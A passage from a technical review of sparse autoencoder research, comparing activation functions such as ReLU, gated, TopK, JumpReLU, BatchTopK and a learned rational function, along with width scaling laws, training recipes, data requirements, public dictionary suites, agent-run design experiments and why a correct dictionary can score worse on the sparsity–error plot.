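The starting point is the ReLU autoencoder that Bricken and colleagues described in 2023. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used it as the baseline for their gated autoencoders on three language models, and published the L0 and loss of many individual autoencoders. The table below shows three pairs of these autoencoders from layer 20 of Gemma-7B. The two autoencoders in each pair give the model almost the same prediction loss when their reconstructions replace its activations. The model's normal loss is 2.543.

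| Site | ReLU: L0 | ReLU: loss | Gated: L0 | Gated: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 27.8 | 3.028 | 12.3 | 3.029 |
| MLP output | 56.8 | 2.561 | 24.4 | 2.560 |
| Attention output | 32.6 | 2.547 | 14.8 | 2.547 |

The gated autoencoders used 55–57% fewer active latents than the ReLU autoencoders at all three sites, although their dictionaries were smaller (131,072 latents compared with about 197,000). They also had lower delta loss at equal L0. In the residual stream, at an L0 of about 28, delta loss was 0.25 for gated and 0.49 for ReLU.

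Dead latents are not a serious problem for these pairs, since at least 88% of the latents in each dictionary were alive, but they are a serious problem at other layers. In the residual stream at layer 27, a ReLU autoencoder with an L0 of 30.5 had a loss of 7.53, and a gated one with an L0 of 25.9 had a loss of 4.00. But only 1.1% of the ReLU latents (about 2,200) were alive, compared with 32% of the gated ones (about 42,000). Much of the difference in loss could come from failed training runs instead of the activation function.

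The paper's main text reports an improvement at every site, but an appendix lists one exception among the MLP and residual sites of Gemma-7B. The result also extends to a second model family. At the attention output of layer 4 in Pythia-2.8B, a gated autoencoder with an L0 of 38 had a slightly lower loss than a ReLU autoencoder with an L0 of 62.

ReLU autoencoders tend to have many weak activations. Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention that simply removing these after training might narrow the gap, because it would imitate the gate's threshold. They did not do this for the baseline, so the "half the L0" result compares gated autoencoders with unpruned ReLU ones.

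### TopK (June 2024)

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU, gated and ProLU autoencoders. At a width of 32,768, TopK had a lower MSE than ReLU at the same L0 and about the same MSE as gated. At a width of 131,072 on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, it had a lower delta loss than all three others. At an L0 of 128, TopK's error fell faster than ReLU's as the dictionary grew, so its lead was larger in wide dictionaries. The paper plots these results as curves without printing the values, so it is hard to tell how large the lead was.

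*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) compared TopK and ReLU autoencoders on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B at layers 7, 15 and 23. TopK cut L0 from about 150 to 50, while variance explained and delta loss stayed the same or improved. The paper's formula for variance explained does not subtract the mean, but this does not affect rankings within a layer.

This is a larger saving than the gated autoencoders achieved, but it does not show that TopK is better than gated, because the language models and baselines differ. He and colleagues also modified TopK, for example by starting training with many active latents and reducing the number to *k* over the first 10% of the run. They suggest that TopK does better because it shrinks strengths less and removes weakly firing latents. If removing weak latents matters a lot, some of the fall from 150 to 50 comes from latents that contributed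 little to the reconstruction.

The other numbers come from *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (Yin, Townsend and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated autoencoders that Karvonen and colleagues had trained for SAEBench. On layer 8 of Pythia-160M, at a width of 4,096, the ReLU autoencoder had an MSE of 0.0260 at an L0 of 122, and the TopK autoencoder had an MSE of 0.0130 at an L0 of 160.

TopK had more active latents, so some of this difference is due to L0. We can roughly limit that share by assuming that the ReLU autoencoder's error falls in inverse proportion to L0, which would be a steep curve. Its error would then be 0.0198 at an L0 of 160, and TopK's would still be 34% lower. Three groups have now found a clear lead for TopK over ReLU on models from different families, the best-replicated result for these designs.

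### JumpReLU (July 2024)

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan et al.) compared JumpReLU with gated and TopK autoencoders at three sites in each of layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. All the autoencoders had a width of 131,072 and trained on 8 billion tokens, by which point their training curves had flattened. The gated autoencoders used either the original L1 penalty or a later one that accounts for the lengths of the decoder directions.

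At the same L0, JumpReLU had consistently lower reconstruction error than gated dictionaries and matched or often slightly beat TopK. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call it a "mild improvement" over earlier methods when training compute is also considered. The experiment had no ReLU baseline, so it does not show how far JumpReLU is from the 2023 starting point.

JumpReLU's lead over gated autoencoders may come partly from allowing latents that fire very often. JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated autoencoders did. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest that penalizing such latents might push JumpReLU's curve back towards the gated one. If so, gated autoencoders would already be close to the best possible curve for dictionaries without very frequent latents.

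They asked other researchers to repeat the comparison on other models. The SAEBench autoencoders for Pythia-160M offer a small test:

| Design | L0 | MSE | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 155 | 0.0134 | 0.116 |
| TopK | 160 | 0.0130 | 0.125 |

TopK has 3% lower error but also 3% more active latents, which could account for most or all of the difference. JumpReLU has a 7% lower delta loss despite using fewer active latents. With one autoencoder of each kind, differences this small could easily be noise, so it is sensible to treat the two as tied.

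### BatchTopK (December 2024)

Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on two models, with *k* set to 16, 32 and 64. On layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, they used widths from 3,072 to 24,576 for the comparison with TopK and a width of 12,288 for the comparison with JumpReLU. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the width was 16,384. As with TopK, the paper plots the errors but does not print them. The order of the designs was as follows:

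| Comparison | Normalised MSE | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK and TopK, GPT-2 Small | BatchTopK better, with few exceptions | BatchTopK better, with few exceptions |
| BatchTopK and TopK, Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK better | BatchTopK better |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU, GPT-2 Small | BatchTopK better at every *k* | BatchTopK better at every *k* |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU, Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK better at every *k* | BatchTopK better at 16, JumpReLU better at 32 and 64 |

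BatchTopK's lead over TopK is credible because the only difference between them is that BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. Its lead over JumpReLU is less certain. All the autoencoders trained on 1 billion tokens, an eighth of what the JumpReLU paper used. One practitioner found that L0 can take about 1 billion tokens to fall noticeably with the original JumpReLU method, so the baseline may have spent most of its run far from its final sparsity. All the designs also shared one learning rate.

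Bussmann and colleagues criticise the JumpReLU paper for comparing autoencoders whose L0 values only roughly matched. This objection applies to the paper's interpretability study, where raters saw latents from the autoencoders closest to a target L0. It is weaker against the frontier plots, which show whole curves.

Researchers still disagree about which of these designs is ahead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat both BatchTopK and JumpReLU as state of the art. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, which trained dictionaries for Qwen3 models, chose JumpReLU as a slight Pareto improvement over gated and TopK. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) instead groups JumpReLU with ReLU and gated, and states that the TopK family balances sparsity and reconstruction better. Both papers base these rankings on earlier work, not new experiments.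 Two papers from the same year can cite opposite orders because the differences are small and depend on the model, the measure and the training run.

### AdaptiveK (August 2025)

AdaptiveK sets the number of active latents according to the complexity of the text. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate 250,000 texts from 0 to 10, based on vocabulary, sentence structure, density of ideas and three other criteria. They trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the last token's activation. On Pythia-70M, the correlation between predictions and ratings was 0.72. An S-shaped function converts the predicted rating into a value of *k* between 20 and 320, and the autoencoder keeps that many latents.

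Yao and colleagues trained AdaptiveK and seven other designs, all at a width of 16,384, on eight language models, from Pythia-70M to the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. In their plots, AdaptiveK had the lowest error at equal L0 on every model. Taken at face value, this would be the most consistent improvement since 2024.

The problem is the amount of training. Each text contributed only its last token, so every autoencoder trained on 250,000 activations. Karvonen and colleagues used 500 million, or 2,000 times as many. At a batch size of 2,048, the whole run is about 122 steps. In a TopK baseline with *k* = 20, the average latent fires about 300 times during training:

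$$\frac{250{,}000 \times 20}{16{,}384} \approx 305$$

With 500 million tokens, it would fire about 610,000 times. The comparison is fair in that the baselines had the same data as AdaptiveK, but it mostly measures which design learns fastest in the first 122 steps of training, and that design might no longer lead after 100,000 steps.

AdaptiveK's own scores suggest that it was also far from fully trained. On Gemma 2 2B, it used 214 latents on average and explained 74% of the variance according to three of the paper's tables, or 80% according to a fourth. In tests by Luo and colleagues, a BatchTopK autoencoder explained about 73% on the same model with roughly 20 latents. The comparison is rough because the two papers measured variance over different tokens, but that alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in L0.

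Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is small and attribute this to the cost of the ratings. They note that only the probe needs rated texts, so the autoencoder could train on as much data as any other. A test with more training data therefore seems affordable. AdaptiveK's position on the frontier is unknown until someone runs one.

### A learned activation function (June 2026)

The designs so far use an activation function that a person chose. Yin and colleagues let training choose it. Their Rational SAE passes each score $z_i$ through a ratio of two polynomials, *P* and *Q*, and replaces negative results with zero:

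$$f_i = C_{\text{out}}\,\max\left(0,\ \frac{P(z_i/C_{\text{in}})}{Q(z_i/C_{\text{in}})}\right)$$

All latents share the same function. *P* has degree 9 and *Q* has degree 8. *Q* is constructed to be at least 1, so the function never divides by zero. The only new parameters are the 18 coefficients and the two scales, $C_{\text{in}}$ and $C_{\text{out}}$.

A Rational SAE starts as a copy of a finished autoencoder, with the polynomials set to imitate its activation function. All the weights then train on another 20.5 million tokens, about 4% of the original training, while a penalty keeps L0 within about 2% of its old value. An improvement could therefore come from the extra training or from the new function. To separate these, Yin and colleagues repeated the procedure with the function held fixed. These are the errors on layer 8 of Pythia-160M at a width of 4,096:

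| Starting autoencoder | L0 | MSE before | MSE after, function fixed | MSE after, function trained | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 122 | 0.0260 | 0.0254 | 0.0169 | 35% |
| JumpReLU | 155 | 0.0134 | 0.0133 | 0.0131 | 2% |
| TopK | 160 | 0.0130 | 0.0129 | 0.0124 | 5% |

For ReLU, 93% of the improvement came from training the function. The trained function is close to JumpReLU. It has a smooth jump near zero, so it suppresses weak scores and shrinks strong ones less. The designs that already had a threshold gained little.

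Earlier work found that correcting only a ReLU autoencoder's activation strengths leaves most of the gap to gated autoencoders. Here, training the directions while keeping ReLU also achieved little, but changing both the directions and the function achieved a lot. This suggests that a better activation function helps mainly by allowing training to find better directions.

We can also use these results to estimate the gap between ReLU and TopK at a lower L0. At an L0 of about 40, the Rational SAE lowered the ReLU autoencoder's error by 25%, which closed about 80% of the gap to TopK. The gap was therefore about 31% of the ReLU error (25%/0.8). This is close to the estimate of at least 34% at an L0 of 160.

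The paper's largest improvements are much less relevant to the frontier. It reports 75% less error on Pythia-160M and 69% less on Gemma 2 2B, both for ReLU autoencoders, with L0 values of 501 and 1,272. An activation in Pythia-160M has only 768 entries, so a reconstruction from 501 latents is hardly sparse. The largest improvement for TopK on Pythia-160M in the main results, 13%, was at an L0 of 640. The share of live latents in that autoencoder rose from 23% to 100% with the upgrade, which may explain part of the gain.

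The benefit for TopK almost disappears at the sparse end. At an L0 of about 20, the error fell by 0.6% at a width of 4,096 and rose slightly at a width of 65,536. On Gemma 2 2B, the Rational SAE lowered the error of all 18 ReLU autoencoders. Of the 36 JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders, it lowered the error of only 27 and raised it for seven.

Yin and colleagues also prove that the best possible Rational SAE is never worse than the best ReLU autoencoder at the same L0, because the ratio of polynomials can equal ReLU exactly. They prove an improvement over JumpReLU and TopK only under extra assumptions about the remaining errors, and for TopK only when *k* is large enough. The condition on *k* fits the experiments, where the gains over TopK were mostly larger at higher L0.

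### The gaps side by side

Rows with the same letter in the last column share a language model, layer and measure, so their gaps can be compared. Rows with a dash can't be compared with any other row.

| Change | Model, layer and width | Gap | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU to gated | Gemma-7B, layer 20, 131,072 (ReLU: 196,608) | 55–57% lower L0 at equal loss | A |
| ReLU to TopK (Gao and colleagues) | GPT-2 Small, layer 8, 131,072 | Lower delta loss, no values printed | – |
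| ReLU to TopK (He and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, layers 7, 15 and 23, 32,768 | About 67% lower L0 at equal or better fidelity | – |
| ReLU to TopK | Pythia-160M, layer 8, 4,096 | About 31% lower MSE at L0 40, at least 34% at L0 160 | B |
| TopK to JumpReLU | Gemma 2 9B, layers 9, 20 and 31, 131,072 | Equal or slightly better, no values printed | – |
| TopK to JumpReLU | Pythia-160M, layer 8, 4,096 | About equal at L0 155–160 | B |
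| TopK to BatchTopK | GPT-2 Small, layer 8, 3,072 to 24,576; Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, 16,384 | Better, no values printed | – |
| Seven designs to AdaptiveK | Eight models, 16,384 | Better after 122 steps, no values printed | – |
| ReLU to Rational | Pythia-160M, layer 8, 4,096 | 35% lower MSE at L0 122 | B |
| JumpReLU to Rational | Pythia-160M, layer 8, 4,096 | 2% lower MSE at L0 155 | B |
| TopK to Rational | Pythia-160M, layer 8, 4,096 | 5% lower MSE at L0 160 | B |

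Filling in the missing values by measuring published autoencoders can give odd results. Yin and colleagues evaluated two public autoencoders for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, a TopK one from OpenAI and a ReLU one from another developer. The TopK autoencoder had 37% more squared error but a 20% lower delta loss, and it used 32 latents instead of 51. It was trained with Gao and colleagues' method, which rescales each activation first and so never minimises the raw squared error. The two dictionaries also differ in width. Ranking these two autoencoders is therefore very weak evidence about how ReLU and TopK compare.

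The gains have clearly become smaller on Set B, which is the best basis for judging this. Switching from ReLU to TopK removed about a third of the error, while switching from TopK to the Rational SAE removed a twentieth of what was left. At an L0 of 160, the first reduction was more than ten times as large as the second in absolute terms.

The steepness of the curve makes it possible to compare percentage reductions in L0 with percentage reductions in error. Yin and colleagues report that their upgraded ReLU autoencoder reached the original error with about half as many latents. Together with the 35% reduction in error at equal L0, this gives a steepness *b* of about 0.6. On such a curve, gated autoencoders, which halved L0, and TopK, which cut error by one third, made improvements of about the same size. The 5% gain over TopK would be equivalent to only about 7% fewer active latents, or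 149 instead of 160.

*AbsTopK* (2025) offers a theoretical reason for this pattern. It treats an activation function as the solution to a small optimisation problem, in which the strength *f* should stay close to the score *z* but each unit of sparsity penalty *R* costs λ:

$$\min_{f\ge 0}\ \tfrac12 (f-z)^2 + \lambda R(f)$$

If *R* is the L1 penalty, the solution subtracts λ from every score and sets negative results to zero. This becomes ReLU as λ approaches zero. If *R* is instead the L0 penalty, which counts active latents, the solution keeps scores above $\sqrt{2\lambda}$ unchanged and sets the rest to zero, which is JumpReLU. TopK solves the same problem with a limit on L0 instead of a penalty.

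The argument does not predict the size of any gap, and it leaves out the L1 penalty used to train ReLU autoencoders. But it suggests that the first step was special because moving from ReLU to any of the 2024 designs changes the problem the encoder solves, while moving between those designs changes only how the threshold is set. The Rational SAE fits this account, since its activation function developed a jump when it started from ReLU and changed little when it started from a design that already had one.

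The ReLU baseline is the weakest part of this conclusion. In set B, 24% of its latents were dead, and nobody had pruned its weak activations. With a better-trained ReLU autoencoder, the first step would look smaller, though probably still larger than the later ones. In the Rational SAE experiment that kept the activation function fixed, extra training reduced the ReLU autoencoder's error by only 2%.

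There is also less independent evidence about the later steps. Several groups have confirmed the advantage over ReLU, but the results above for BatchTopK, AdaptiveK and the Rational SAE come from the teams that proposed them. Luo and colleagues' Persistent SAE, another 2026 design, showed no clear gain over BatchTopK. Today, the choice between TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU is likely to matter less for reconstruction than training the chosen autoencoder properly.

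## How far width, data and training methods have moved the frontier

Researchers can also lower the curve without changing the activation function, by training a wider dictionary, using more data or changing the training method. Gains from extra width are the best measured of the three, but also the easiest to misread.

### Why a wider dictionary has a lower error

A wider dictionary can include every direction in a narrower one, so its best reconstruction with the same number of latents is at least as good. It is usually better because some of the extra directions lie closer to the activation.

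Suppose the activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and each reconstruction uses a single latent. With four evenly spaced directions, an activation can be up to 45 degrees from the nearest one, and the average squared error is 0.18. Eight directions lower the error to 0.050 and sixteen lower it to 0.013, while L0 stays at 1.

Here each doubling of the width cuts the error to about a quarter, because a circle is one-dimensional. If the activations fill a *D*-dimensional surface, the error falls roughly as $M^{-2/D}$, where *M* is the width. With *D* = 10, doubling the width lowers the error by only about 13%.

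### The scaling law from GPT-4

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders of several widths on GPT-4's activations until the error stopped improving. They found that the normalised MSE follows a joint law in the width *M* and the number of active latents *k*:

$$L(M,k) = e^{-0.50\,+\,0.26\ln k\,-\,0.017\ln M\,-\,0.042\ln k\,\ln M} \;+\; e^{-1.32\,-\,0.085\ln k}$$

The first term falls as the dictionary gets wider, and the second depends only on *k*. The formula gives these errors:

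| Width | *k* = 32 | *k* = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Second term alone | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The last labelled width on the published plot of this law is 100,000, so the values for a million latents are probably extrapolations. The law applies only when *k* is small.

Doubling the width multiplies the first term by $2^{-(0.017+0.042\ln k)}$, a reduction of 11% at *k* = 32 and 14% at *k* = 128, so extra latents help more when more of them can be active. The total error falls by less, about 6% per doubling at *k* = 32 and a width of 131,072. Increasing the number of active latents reduces the error far more. Raising *k* from 32 to 128 at that width lowers the error to 0.34, and a dictionary with *k* = 32 would need about 2.4 million latents to match it.

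Wider dictionaries also take more compute to train. On GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $M^{0.65}$, where $M$ is the width. Compute per token grows in proportion to width, so doubling the width takes about three times as much compute in total. Gao and colleagues note that this pattern must break eventually, because otherwise the amount of training each latent receives would shrink towards zero.

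The numbers don't apply to other language models. At *k* = 32, dictionaries for larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as width increased.

### The part of the error that width does not remove

The second term makes up almost half of the predicted error at *k* = 32 and 131,072 latents, and more than half at a million. Gao and colleagues did not initially expect such a floor, but including one substantially improved their fits. They suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise, which fills so many dimensions that extra directions barely reduce the error. With *D* = 1,000 in the formula for evenly filled surfaces, doubling the width would lower the error by about 0.1%, so the error would look constant over any range of widths that researchers could test.

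Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) propose curvature as another cause in *The Geometric Wall*. If activations lie on a curved surface, a sum of a few straight directions can match a small flat patch but leaves an error where the surface bends. They tested whether this geometry explains differences between layers, using 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries from all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

Only two widths exist at every layer, too few to estimate an error floor. Zaher and colleagues therefore left the floor out of their main comparison and estimated how quickly the error falls with width. In both models, activation geometry predicted this rate on held-out layers, but layer depth alone did not predict it reliably. Where a floor exists, leaving it out makes the estimated rate too slow, so the rates are best read as descriptions of the widths tested.

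They also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial surfaces, varying dimension and curvature independently. The number of dimensions determined how quickly error fell as width increased, and curvature how much error remained at the largest width. At the few Gemma layers with autoencoders of three or more widths, the fitted error floors followed the predicted order. This supports the geometric account but doesn't rule out noise as part of the floor.

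### Comparing dictionaries of different widths

Gao and colleagues also fitted the lowest error achievable with a given amount of compute, an approach they took from work on scaling laws by Anthropic (2024). But they call it "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. Any reduction in loss is a gain for a language model, which is useful for its predictions, whereas an autoencoder is useful for its latents. A wider autoencoder also has a looser bottleneck, which makes a low error easier to reach. With 32 active latents, going from 131,072 to 1,048,576 latents allows 96 more bits per token for identifying the active ones, which are included in description length but not in L0.

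Extra latents may also go to features the dictionary already has. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models this by supposing that one feature can absorb many latents, as the circle did above. Let the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and let the error on a feature with *m* latents fall as $m^{-\beta}$. If β is smaller than α, the allocation with the lowest error piles latents onto the common features, and the number of features found grows only as

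$$M^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only 5.6 times as many features. These values are invented, and real dictionaries may not be in this regime, but in the model, error can keep falling while most of the new latents represent features that the narrower dictionary had already found.

An infinitely wide dictionary with *k* = 1 reconstructs everything perfectly but is only a lookup table. Gao and colleagues note that, at infinite width, their TopK autoencoders are already optimal before training starts. A perfect score on both sparsity and reconstruction would then not be evidence about the language model, because random directions would achieve it too.

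This case also shows that the fitted floor shouldn't be taken too literally. At *k* = 1, the law's second term is 0.27, but the true error at infinite width is zero. The error must therefore fall below the floor at some width, even if that width is far too large to be practical.

Lower error at a larger width is weak evidence that a method is better, though the improvement is real and may be useful to someone who needs accurate reconstructions.

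### Training recipes

Anthropic published a full training recipe in January 2025. It includes the tanh penalty and the changes to JumpReLU training described earlier, along with starting values and schedules intended to prevent dead latents.

At the start of training, the encoder's biases are set so that far too many latents fire, about 10,000 on each token. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, each one then fires on about 7.6% of tokens. The sparsity coefficient rises gradually, so every latent gets plenty of training before the penalty is strong enough to switch it off.

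The penalty on inactive latents has a weight of 0.000003, compared with 10 to 20 for the sparsity penalty. It has to be tiny because a typical latent is inactive on almost every token, so even a small penalty adds up. The learning rate, 0.0002 by default, stays constant for the first 80% of training and then falls to zero.

This recipe is a useful starting point, but Anthropic published no frontier for it, so the size of its gain is unknown. The team had not tested most of the choices separately and asked readers to treat the update like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

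*Aligned Training*, from May 2026, includes a comparison. It starts from the alignment score, the dot product of a latent's encoder and decoder directions. If an activation is exactly 5 times a latent's decoder direction and the biases are zero, the latent's strength is 5 times its alignment score, so a score of 1 gives the correct strength of 5. In ordinary autoencoders, many latents score near 1, but a substantial group score near 0 and tend to be harder to interpret.

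The method forces every score to be exactly 1. It trains a free vector *a* for each latent and computes the encoder direction *w* from it:

$$w = a + \frac{1 - a\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert_2^2}\; d$$

For example, if *d* = (0.6, 0.8) and *a* = (1, 0), their dot product is 0.6. Adding 0.4 times *d* gives *w* = (1.24, 0.32), whose dot product with *d* is 1. The method adds no settings to tune, and the encoder can still differ from the decoder in every other direction.

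The main test used ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, trained on 50 million tokens from Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The aligned version had a better curve on both models, at all three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000) and all four sparsity levels. The improvement is unusually consistent, but the results appear only as plots, and the baseline was the 2023 design, which had many dead latents. For TopK and BatchTopK, the reported improvement covers only part of the sparsity range. Aligned training therefore clearly improves ReLU autoencoders, but its benefit is less certain for the designs that have replaced them.

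Further training of a finished dictionary can also lower its error. Yin and colleagues gave a public OpenAI TopK autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, with 32 active latents, a new activation function and trained it further. Its MSE fell by 9.3% and its delta loss by 16%. Some of the gain could come from the change in training objective rather than the new activation function, because OpenAI had trained the original on rescaled activations, while the further training used the same error that the evaluation measures.

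### How much data a dictionary needs

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues trained four autoencoder designs on activations from Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. They used 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared the results with autoencoders trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was modestly worse with 5 million tokens than with 500 million, but generally very close with 25 or 50 million.

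"Reconstruction" here means loss recovered relative to setting the activation to zero. This score is lenient in the residual stream, so results that are "very close" could still differ considerably in delta loss.

Reducing squared error seems to require more data. Gao and colleagues' autoencoders, with widths from 2,048 to 65,536, took between 0.6 and 7.9 billion tokens to converge, depending on width and learning rate. The two results are compatible, because most of the improvement can come early in a long run.

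The latents need much more training data to stabilize than the loss does. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent in a small-data dictionary with one in the 500-million-token dictionary and checked whether both the encoder and decoder directions agreed. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents had a strict match after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Even two full-length runs would not match completely, because different random seeds lead to different latents. But the rise from 2% to 29% is large, and loss recovered barely reflects it.

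The choice of tokens also matters. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples with samples chosen to be as spread out as possible. Random samples gave better loss recovered at every budget, especially small ones. Spread-out samples contain more long and unusual activations, so an autoencoder trained on them uses more of its capacity on tokens that are rare in the evaluation text.

Training on 50 million tokens may be enough to get a reasonable point on the plot, but publishing claims about individual latents requires more data and a check that the same latents appear in another run.

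### Trading fidelity for storage

The expander autoencoder, which Mendoza-Smith introduced in July 2026, aims instead to reduce the number of learned values in the dictionary. In the most compressed version for Qwen2.5-3B, each direction has 7 learned values, compared with 2,048 in an ordinary dictionary. With 16,384 latents, this reduces the total from about 34 million to about 115,000, a factor of 293.

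The compressed autoencoder recovered 84% as much of the loss as the ordinary one. If the ordinary autoencoder recovered 95% of the loss, for instance, the compressed one would recover about 80% and damage the model's predictions four times as much. Allowing more values per direction brings the error steadily closer to that of an ordinary dictionary.

Mendoza-Smith also proved that a sparse dictionary can, in principle, still identify which latents produced an activation. The main condition is that any small set of latents affects many different entries of the activation, so that their effects don't overlap too much. The proof assumes no noise, and Mendoza-Smith does not claim that the trained dictionaries meet its conditions.

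At the same width and L0, an expander dictionary has higher reconstruction error than an ordinary one. Its advantage is in storage, which the usual plot of L0 against error does not show.

### Where the large open suites lie

Most people who use sparse dictionaries download them instead of training their own. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, which announced the Qwen3-Instruct suite in June 2026, compares it with four others:

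| Suite | Language models | Widths listed | Activation function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | 16K to 256K | JumpReLU |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 32K and 128K | TopK |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | 16K to 256K | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 32K to 80K | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct | Instruction-tuned Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | 16K and 65K | JumpReLU |

The suites cover a fairly narrow region of the plot. Llama Scope uses about 50 active latents per token, and Qwen3-Instruct has a target of 80 or 160. Gemma Scope has about 12 residual-stream dictionaries per layer in total, with several levels of sparsity at each layer. Zaher and colleagues compared its layers at an L0 of 50. All the listed widths are far below the 16 million latents that Gao and colleagues trained for GPT-4.

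The Qwen3-Instruct team trained its dictionaries on 5 to 9 billion tokens and promised to release the weights in the months after publication. On Qwen3-1.7B, doubling L0 from 80 to 160 had little effect on the average variance explained across layers, but generally lowered the delta loss. In the residual stream and MLP outputs, fidelity was high in the first two layers, dropped sharply soon after, and then gradually recovered.

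On attention outputs, the wider dictionaries were less reliable than the narrower ones at the same L0, and at layer 2 they also explained unusually little of the variance. The paper suggests that extra width splits stable features into less consistent pieces, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a dictionary of 65,000 latents could copy the one with 16,000 and do equally well. The wider ones must have been trained badly, so they missed the lower error that extra latents make possible. One possible reason is that every dictionary in the suite used the same learning rate, whereas Gao and colleagues found that wider ones need a lower rate to converge.

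### AI agents working on the frontier

AI agents have now tried to improve the frontier. *The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, Sakana AI, October 2026) describes a system in which coding agents propose ideas, run experiments and write up the results. One of its five test tasks was to improve on TopK autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The dictionaries had 4,096 latents, with target L0 values of 32 and 128, and the agents could try 20 ideas per run.

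The task rules blocked several easy ways to score well. L0 could exceed its target by at most 5%, loss recovered had to stay within 0.02 of the better baseline, and a design's overall score was the lower of its scores on the two language models. For the final test, the system retrained the winning design from scratch with two new seeds and evaluated it on text the agents had not seen.

In the run that Lange and colleagues highlight, an agent using Claude Opus 5 replaced the single-step encoder. The new encoder picks latents in two rounds, the second based on what the first left unexplained, and then refines their strengths in four learned steps. Its reconstruction error was 28.8% to 53.8% lower than that of matched TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders. At face value, this is at least comparable to the gain from replacing ReLU with TopK, which removed about a third of the error.

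The gain required about 40 times as much training time. The baselines had the same number of tokens and training steps, but they had no way to use the extra compute. Training also covered only about 2 million tokens, or 1,024 steps, so the result doesn't show which design would lead after full-length training. Lange and colleagues chose this run from 14 because an AI reviewer gave its paper the highest score, so it is not a typical result.

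The agent greatly improved the metric it was given, within a small compute budget and under fairly strict rules. Its main idea is close to the matching pursuit autoencoders of 2025, and much of the improvement may come from better encoding instead of better dictionary directions. Running the standard dictionaries with an equally strong solver would help separate the two explanations. The new autoencoder did worse on a test of whether switching off the latents for one class leaves other classes unaffected.

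*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can use a finished dictionary, rather than how far they can move the frontier by training one. The agents searched a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,072 latents for the one that best represents a given concept, such as Portuguese text. The best agent scored 65.8, compared with 85.6 for latents that experts chose. Agents came close to the experts at finding latents that respond selectively to a concept, but were much worse at finding ones that steer the model's output towards it.

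## Why a correct dictionary can lose on the plot

Suppose two concepts, *a* and *b*, have perpendicular directions of length one and always occur together. Every activation that contains them is (1, 1). If only one latent may be active, a latent that points along their sum reconstructs this activation perfectly, while a latent for *a* or *b* alone leaves a squared error of 1. The dictionary with a separate latent for each concept therefore ranks below the one that merges them.

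In this extreme case, merging is hard to call a mistake. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, note that it is impossible to separate two features that always occur together in the data. But the correct dictionary can also lose when the concepts often occur apart. Suppose 30% of tokens contain only *a*, 30% contain only *b*, and 40% contain both. The correct dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). A rival tilts each direction towards the other, to (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. With the best choice of latents and strengths, their mean squared errors are:

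| Latents allowed per token | Correct dictionary | Tilted dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Two | 0 | 0.12 |

With one latent per token, the correct dictionary perfectly reconstructs tokens that contain one concept but misses a concept on 40% of tokens. The tilted dictionary has a small error on every token, but its average error is half that of the correct one. The tokens contain 1.4 concepts on average, which is the true L0 of these data. When both dictionaries can use an average of 1.4 latents per token, the correct one has no error and the ranking reverses.

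### Fifty known features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 therefore has a correct value and is not a free choice. Their main experiment, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, used artificial activations built from 50 features at right angles in a 100-dimensional space. The most common feature is present on about a third of inputs and the rarest on one in twenty. Random correlations make some pairs of features occur together more often than chance and others less often. The true L0 is 11.

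They trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 50 latents, the correct width. At an L0 of 11, the autoencoder learned the true features. At 18, it found many of them but also learned some mixtures. At 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for common features were the worst affected.

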